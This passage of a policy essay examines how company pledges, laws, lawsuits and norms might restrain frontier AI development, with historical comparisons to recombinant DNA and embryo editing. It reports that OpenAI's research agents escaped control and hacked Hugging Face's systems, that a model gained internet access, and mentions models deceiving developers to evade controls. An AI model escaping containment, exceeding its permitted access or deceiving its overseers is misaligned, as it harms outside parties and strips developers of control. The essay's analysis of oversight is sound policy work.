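Employees can see much that outsiders can't, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. The race to the top that Amodei describes depends partly on where those researchers choose to work. But managers can ignore their staff. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster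 testing.

Customers mostly care about promises that protect them. A hospital that buys access to a model wants the model to be reliable and patients' records to stay private, and it can switch to another provider. It has much less reason to ask how the company tests a prototype that nobody will ever buy, although a test of that kind harmed Hugging Face.

Investors want companies to avoid lawsuits and scandals, but they also want growth. Basu describes both motives at work on the day of the accord. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.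 Shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares, however many people a company harms. They therefore have much more reason to hold a company to promises that protect its value than to promises that protect everyone else.

Outside evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises. They have the expertise, and their careers, unlike those of employees, don't depend on the company's success. However, they usually need the company's permission to get access and to publish what they learn. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research. The redactions may have been justified, but they left readers to take much of the conclusion on trust.

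Companies may also keep promises to persuade politicians that a law is unnecessary, but they have this incentive only while a law seems likely. In September 2026 Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so the companies had little reason to worry about a federal law in the short term. Voters' growing concern about AI before the midterm elections gave them some reason to worry about one later.

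### The record of the 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already made promises to a president on 21 July 2023. They agreed to test their models' security, protect model weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model), develop watermarks for AI-generated images and sound, and report what their systems could and couldn't do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Nine more companies joined over the following year. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The 2026 accord requires every company to have an outside auditor, but it still doesn't specify who would hold the companies to account.

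*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what each of the 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

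These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might have excellent security but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. A company that scored zero may therefore have done something, but the public has no evidence that it complied. Christiano gives a separate reason for concern about security, saying that unsophisticated intruders recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

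A high score is hard to interpret too. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising anything, and the study has no comparison group of similar companies that made no promise. Some commitments were so vague that the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them. The study is good evidence that companies can sign the same promise and then behave very differently, at least in public, but it doesn't show how much the promise changed their behavior.

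### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

The promises most relevant to slowing AI development are in companies' own safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will need if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if their capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

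A conditional promise like this costs a company almost nothing unless a model later crosses the line. Anthropic took on some real expense in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The company could still sell the model.

A promise to stop while rivals continue is much harder to keep, and companies have weakened such promises. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included announcing the change publicly first and keeping its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

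In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained the change by saying he thought it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

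This decision is partly defensible. If one careful company stops and the others don't, the careless ones may reach dangerous capabilities first, and a promise that a company doesn't expect to keep misleads anyone who relies on it. But competitors were also racing in 2023, and that was the only reason a promise to pause regardless of what they did was worth making. Anthropic dropped the promise when automated AI research was getting closer and the promise was more likely to matter. Changing the policy openly was better than quietly breaking it, but the effect is much the same for anyone who had been counting on the pause.

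Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This assurance depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the old policy tied a pause to tests and safeguards that outsiders could at least read about.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did briefly stop some of its work in 2026. On 18 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

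OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

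The September pause shows that a leading company can stop its most advanced work without waiting for its rivals or a law. The pause lasted 11 days. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, that is about a tenth of one doubling, and the delay was probably smaller because researchers could keep planning and writing code. OpenAI therefore gave up a little progress and got a safer training system.

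The pause also did not affect the rest of OpenAI's business. Brockman signed the accord during the pause, and on the same day OpenAI presented new products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. OpenAI can fairly distinguish between developing a model and selling one, but this also means that the pause cost it little income.

These pauses differ from the promise that Anthropic dropped. OpenAI could see a specific fault and fix it in days or weeks. If a company found that it had no reliable way to align its next model, it would not know when it could resume, while its rivals kept going. No company has yet paused for that reason.

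### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic has also begun to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with lasting access. Amodei wants every frontier company to have them.

An ordinary auditor visits briefly and examines what the company provides, while an embedded evaluator can attend meetings, follow a training run and ask staff why a test result was removed from a report. This makes it harder for a company to prepare for an inspection and relax afterwards. It also means problems are found sooner, which matters if capabilities advance noticeably within a few months.

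Amodei writes that the White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. This overstates the accord, because a company could meet its requirement for an independent outside assessment with one short visit a year.

Embedded evaluators have weaknesses. People who spend months with a team tend to grow sympathetic to it, and a company that invites evaluators can stop inviting them. Their usefulness to the public also depends on what they are allowed to publish, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. The arrangement is too new for anyone to know whether an evaluator who found something seriously wrong could get a company to stop.

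### Who decides what counts as oversight

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the accord has a more basic fault than its lack of penalties, because it lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. One company could let its auditor examine the records of every training run for six months, while another could show its auditor a set of written procedures for two days. Both would have had an outside assessment, so neither would have broken the accord, and a penalty for breaking it would make no difference.

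David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took a much more favourable view. In a post that Basu quotes, he credited Trump with getting the companies to start "accepting responsibility" for safety. This is partly true, because a company that has signed the accord will find it hard to argue later that outside audits are unreasonable or that safety is a matter for engineers and not directors. But accepting responsibility usually means answering to someone if things go wrong, and under the accord the companies answer to their own boards.

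The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers a more careful defence. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) regards the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The general case for self-regulation is that companies understand their models best and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave an example, perhaps unintentionally, when he told reporters, according to Duball, that technological progress had helped to make an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete.

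This is a good argument for letting experts keep the detailed rules up to date, but a weaker one for letting each company write its own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A common standard would meet much of Wheeler's objection, and the signatories of the accord could agree on one at the regular meetings they promised to hold. But American law requires nearly all brokers to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and a government commission supervises it. An AI standards body without that backing would depend on the goodwill of the companies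 it judged.

Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord "a start", so even some signatories don't defend it as a complete system. Wheeler and the accord's defenders disagree partly about what should come next.

### Which promises companies have kept

Companies have mostly kept the promises that let them carry on with their work. They have published safety frameworks, tested models before release and added safeguards when a test gave a worrying result. These steps cost money, but they help sell the product, and outsiders can check at least some of them.

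Companies have been worse at keeping promises of scarce resources, especially when outsiders can't check them. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team never received it, according to people familiar with its work. The promise was more precise than most because it included a number, but only OpenAI knew how it divided up its chips, and the public learned of the shortfall after the team had broken up.

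The promise to pause even if rivals continue has the poorest record. OpenAI added an exception to its framework and Anthropic withdrew its commitment, both because of what competitors might do. Pressure from staff and customers hasn't been strong enough to prevent these changes, and investors have little reason to oppose them.

OpenAI's pauses followed a different kind of pressure. Another company had caught OpenAI's agents breaking in, METR had investigated, politicians were calling for rules, and a group of lawyers had filed a lawsuit over the attack. It is impossible to tell how much these pressures influenced OpenAI and how much its own alarm did. But the harm was public and OpenAI was clearly to blame, so doing nothing, like pausing, would have hurt the company.

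If this pattern holds, the signatories of the White House accord will probably set up the monitoring, internal teams and board committees, since well-run companies have their own reasons to want them. The outside audits are harder to predict, because they could reveal embarrassing failures and each company can decide how searching to make them. Without a new law or agreement from rivals, any signatory could make its promise much easier to check by publishing the auditor's instructions and findings, leaving out only details that would help thieves or attackers.

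## Restriction by law

A company can't withdraw from a law as it can from a promise, such as the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped. How much a law slows AI development depends on what it requires, which can be anything from publishing a document to stopping work altogether.

The table puts seven legal tools in order, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Tool | What triggers it | Who decides | What it would prevent |
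|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A company builds or releases a frontier model | The company chooses its safety measures but must publish them | Secrecy about known risks |
| Incident reporting | Something goes badly wrong | The company reports, and officials choose how to respond | Repeats of the same failure |
| Testing before release | A company wants to release a model | The company, outside testers or officials assess the danger | Release of a model that nobody has checked |
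| Licensing | A company wants to release a model | A regulator must give approval | Release of a model that fails to satisfy the regulator |
| Power to block training | A model looks dangerous before release | A regulator or a judge | Further work on that model |
| Limits on speed | Capabilities rise by more than a set amount | The law sets the limit and a regulator measures progress | Capabilities outrunning safety work |
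| Moratorium | A company tries to build a banned kind of system | The legislature, in advance | Any such system, safe or not |

Lighter rules, such as disclosure requirements, often make stricter ones possible, since a regulator who can't see test results has little basis for blocking a model. But disclosure, testing and licensing rules mostly take effect at release, so they do little to restrain automated AI research.

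### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. If a company breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

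This penalty turns part of a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. SB 53 therefore wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. A penalty of a million dollars is also very small for a company worth more than a trillion.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. In June 2026, Amodei and his company proposed a federal version that would add checks by an independent evaluator and regular reports on each developer's overall risks.

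SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the attack may not have met that test, even though hundreds of agents had escaped OpenAI's control. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would drop the requirement of actual harm but leave out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

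The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties drafted in the House of Representatives in July 2026, covers both situations. The bill treats loss of control as an incident whether or not it hurts anyone (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, and the government would keep a public register of large developers.

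Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a direct response to the July open letter. The monitoring might give CAISI warning of a sudden acceleration but wouldn't slow it down.

### Testing and licensing

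The EU AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union to publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document how the model works. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. But developers do the testing themselves, and no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. The Act also largely exempts research before a model reaches the market, so it does little about a prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

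American senators have proposed letting officials examine AI models before release. Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The fine for refusing would start at $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which a leading company might choose to pay. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes an earlier bill by Josh Hawley that would make testing by the Department of Energy mandatory, with higher fines of at least $1 million a day.

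Neither bill has become law. Warner later tried to get the Senate to pass a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board. A Republican objection blocked it, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 1 October 2026).

Under a testing rule, a company can usually release its model unless a regulator steps in, whereas a licensing rule makes it wait for approval. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models, with independent organisations carrying out the tests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They regard a revised version of the FRONTIER Act as less prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards, though it too would let the government block dangerous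 models.

### Stopping a model before or after release

"Kill-switch" bills would ensure that someone can turn an AI system off. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one in the House in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would also have to preserve records of failures, which the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill* presents as a way to learn from those failures.

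Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his own version, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. The attempt failed, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Kennedy had clashed over the bill with Rand Paul, a fellow Republican.

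A kill switch is useful only if people notice the danger in time and the switch still works. If thieves have copied a model's weights, or the model has copied itself to other computers, the developer can't shut down every copy. An order to shut down one model also doesn't prevent the developer from training another.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would let the government act earlier. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current federal proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before staff use them and before release. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work. These powers would cover prototypes a company never intends to sell. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a law that requires more tests also needs rules for containing the systems being tested.

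### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five principles:

1. **Risk assessments:** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing:** The government or licensed outside testers examine models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
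3. **Embedded evaluators:** Every company has to admit them, on the model of bank supervisors.
4. **A speed limit:** A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing the frontier:** A company can't train or deploy a model above set levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

In his June proposal, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of dangerous models. The November principles also cover training and the use of models inside the company, where automated AI research happens.

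The speed limit would matter more as research became more automated. If full automation brought a leap in capability every day, as Samuel Hammond predicts, a 60-day wait after each leap would allow only about six a year. Häggström assumes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely dangerous systems. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would then add at most 12 weeks, while Amodei's proposed law would add between 12 and 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, since people and older models could keep working during each wait.

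A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant". Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, but they would need a reliable measure of capability. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing one based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity measure may miss some dangerous progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

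The speed limit also depends on the embedded evaluators. Without them, a regulator would struggle to tell whether a company was secretly using its new model to write training code.

The SAFE AI Act is more flexible. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or what goes into developing its models, such as compute. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers may build systems above a given level of capability. A fixed wait between models doesn't achieve that by itself, because a company could still make a very large jump after each wait.

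### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc reported in mid-September that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on that proposal or on the bills from Kennedy and Hawley (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

A ban on superintelligent AI would require lawmakers to define a system that nobody has yet built. If officials could act only once a model was clearly superintelligent, they might be too late to stop it. They would therefore have to restrict weaker models or the research leading to superintelligence, so a ban that looked narrow might have to stop much of frontier AI development.

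Amodei thinks a general pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. However, his fifth principle could force a company to pause if its safety work fell behind. If no company knew how to make the next generation safe, they would all have to stop. His law would then work much like a moratorium, though a company could resume as soon as it met the standard.

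### The route through the courts

State officials can ask a judge to apply existing law to AI companies without waiting for new legislation. Two attorneys general have done so against OpenAI.

On 28 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would keep children off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. Uthmeier argues that the company has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Only a judge would need to agree to this restriction, which is one of the heaviest on the scale.

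California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that the company's work on advanced models without adequate safeguards is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

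Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public with its promises about safety. If a court agrees, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their voluntary commitments, because breaking them could be expensive. But their lawyers may then advise them to promise less.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. That doesn't excuse the attack, but it is a fair objection to restraining AI development through lawsuits, because an order against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to continue. A judge would also have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard, probably with less technical help than a specialist regulator would have. Lawsuits work best for punishing a company for harm already done, though an early injunction could prevent some harm.

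### Whether law is too slow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments facing AI to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Efforts to regulate AI in Europe and the United States support the comparison. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block dangerous models. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

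Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then. Companies might automate most AI research before regulators could set their first speed limit.

Congress could give an agency broad powers and let it update the details as AI changes, rather than setting every rule in advance. It could also bring in the most urgent powers first. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The government can also act quickly under existing powers, as it did with the export controls on Anthropic's models in mid-2026.

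An official who can stop a company's work overnight could use that power to punish a political opponent or help a friend. Amodei's June proposal therefore limits the government's blocking power to four kinds of risk and calls for protection against favouritism. Courts can review an emergency order after it takes effect, but a company might lose months of work to an order that turns out to be unjustified.

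Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A law passed in 2023 might have targeted the wrong dangers, while one that takes effect in 2028 might come too late to address the worst ones. The slowness of lawmaking is therefore a good reason to prepare legal powers early. It is a weak argument against having any law, and counts most against laws that try to fix technical details for years.

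Politics may also be changing. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump's opposition to regulation as an obstacle to agreement. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills and expected Democrats to take control of Congress in January. The Democrats now have preventing AI's worst harms as one of their aims, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

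### Whether officials can draw the line

Regulators often know less about a technology than the companies they regulate. The thresholds that lawmakers have chosen for frontier models are a good example. A common estimate of the compute needed for the first stage of training is:

operations ≈ 6 × (adjustable numbers in the model) × (pieces of text in the training data)

Training a model with one trillion adjustable numbers on 15 trillion pieces of text would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just under California's threshold and nine times Europe's. Reinforcement learning would add to the total.

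Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a company can estimate how much compute a model will use before training it. But compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent progress.

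Those models would therefore fall below SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, unless the state counts operations differently. Anthropic could still have to publish its safety framework if it has trained a larger model, but it might not have to publish a report on each of the smaller ones.

Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. More and more dangerous models would fall below a fixed threshold. If lawmakers kept lowering it, the law would eventually cover many harmless models too.

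Lawmakers could instead define frontier models by their capabilities. Warner's July bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) covers any model that performs very well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) leaves officials to set "capability or other thresholds". Such definitions can keep up with better algorithms, but a company may not know whether its model is covered until it has trained and tested it, which is too late to follow a rule about training.

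The law would work better if it used a company's total compute or research spending to decide who must submit to testing, and the test results to decide which models face limits. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can't easily hide the huge number of chips it needs to compete at the frontier. This approach wouldn't rely on the size of a single training run, but small companies with unusually good algorithms might escape notice.

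Officials can also hire people who know more than they do. AISI's tests for cheating show that a public agency can produce useful evidence about frontier models. The law could also require companies to prove that a model is safe enough, so that officials would not have to prove that it is dangerous. Officials would still have to judge the proof, and neither they nor the companies know how to show that a much more capable model will stay under control. That ignorance is partly a reason to limit the speed of AI development.

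### Whether the rules would favour the companies that propose them

Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the firms they are meant to govern. David Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) also describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

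A safety rule that applies to every company can still give large ones an advantage. Suppose audits and paperwork cost each company $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Licensing could be especially hard on newcomers, who might have to wait months for permission while an established company kept selling its approved models. Regulators may also rely on the leading companies for expertise and come to define safety as what those companies already do.

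Amodei's plan avoids some of this by applying only to companies at or near the frontier. The speed limit would restrict Anthropic's own research, while a competitor well behind the frontier could keep catching up. Many existing rules and proposals also spare small firms. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, and the Great American AI Act would exclude developers with $50 million or less.

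Anthropic has also started to accept some limits itself. Parekh reports that it has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, and paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company can reverse them. The steps make it less likely that the proposal is only a trick to hold back competitors. But a company that has already slowed down has a commercial reason to want a law that slows its rivals.

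Amodei also supports tighter export controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors without restricting Anthropic's own models. Sacks's charge is more plausible for these controls than for the speed limit. But a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public, as honest accountants benefit from laws against fraud.

Groups that don't sell frontier models have asked for strict rules too. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They didn't trust AI companies to write their own rules.

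The design of a law can reduce the risk of capture. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the government license the outside evaluators and require an annual report on whether the audit industry has stayed independent of AI companies. Lawmakers could also stop officials from moving straight into jobs at companies they regulated.

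Without a law, AI companies have even more influence over the rules, as they do under the White House accord. People who defeat a bill because they fear regulatory capture may therefore leave the companies with more control than the bill would have given them.

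## How moral norms and laws restrained earlier technologies

Most proposed laws on frontier AI have not passed, and companies' promises about it are only a few years old. Efforts to restrain older technologies have a longer record. Since the 1970s, people have used norms and laws to restrain genetic engineering, the editing of human embryos, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, with very different results. A norm here is a moral constraint that members of a profession or community share and expect one another to keep.

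### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that carries tumour genes. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that a colleague warned him the new DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off on the work.

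Berg then chaired a committee of scientists that, in July 1974, asked other scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria.

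This limit was purely moral, since no law forbade the experiments. The 11 signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay some worthwhile research. Several worked on recombinant DNA, so they were giving up experiments of their own.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed the moratorium. No breach came to light, but nobody was inspecting laboratories, so one could have gone unnoticed.

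The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set the main condition that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. Safeguards would be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more. A few experiments stayed off limits, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

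In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines. Some experiments required strains of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH could still enforce its guidelines by withholding money, because it funded the vast majority of the research.

Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The moratorium is good evidence that a profession can stop itself quickly. But a catastrophe probably would not have happened anyway, so the moratorium is weak evidence that a norm can prevent one.

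### Gene-edited babies

A change to an early embryo's genes can pass to all of the resulting person's descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly accepted its use. They supported laboratory research on embryos in the meantime (National Academies, *On Human Gene Editing*, 2015).

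China already had rules against starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, but they were weak. The Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) explains that ethics guidelines from 2003 prohibited it but set no penalty. Separate rules on fertility treatment allowed medical institutions to be fined up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300). The criminal code didn't mention gene-edited babies.

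He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, broke both the norm and the rules. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), prosecutors showed that his team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. The team wanted to produce babies immune to the virus. Two of the women gave birth to a total of three babies.

He announced the first births in November 2018, as scientists were gathering in Hong Kong for a second summit. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the work irresponsible and the medical reason for it inadequate, but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. The organisers were defending a norm against doing this too early, which is easier to weaken than a norm against ever doing it.

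In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court convicted all three of illegal medical practice because there was no specific crime to charge them with. China then created one, and since March 2021 anyone who illegally implants an edited embryo can face up to seven years in prison, according to China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment* (2020).

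The United States restricts embryo editing through a paragraph of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for about a decade. The paragraph bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos, which in effect makes pregnancies with those embryos illegal. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, said the paragraph had "held a line" while people discussed whether the ban should be permanent.

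Companies are now challenging that line. Undark reports that several start-ups became interested in embryo editing in 2025, and that one biotech founder suggested implanting edited embryos abroad, perhaps within one to two years. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) responded to such plans by repeating a call from three gene-therapy organisations for a 10-year moratorium. Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) made a similar case in August 2026. Weeks later, Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) described Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show the benefits outweigh the risks. The company has promised to work only in the United States and to obey US laws.

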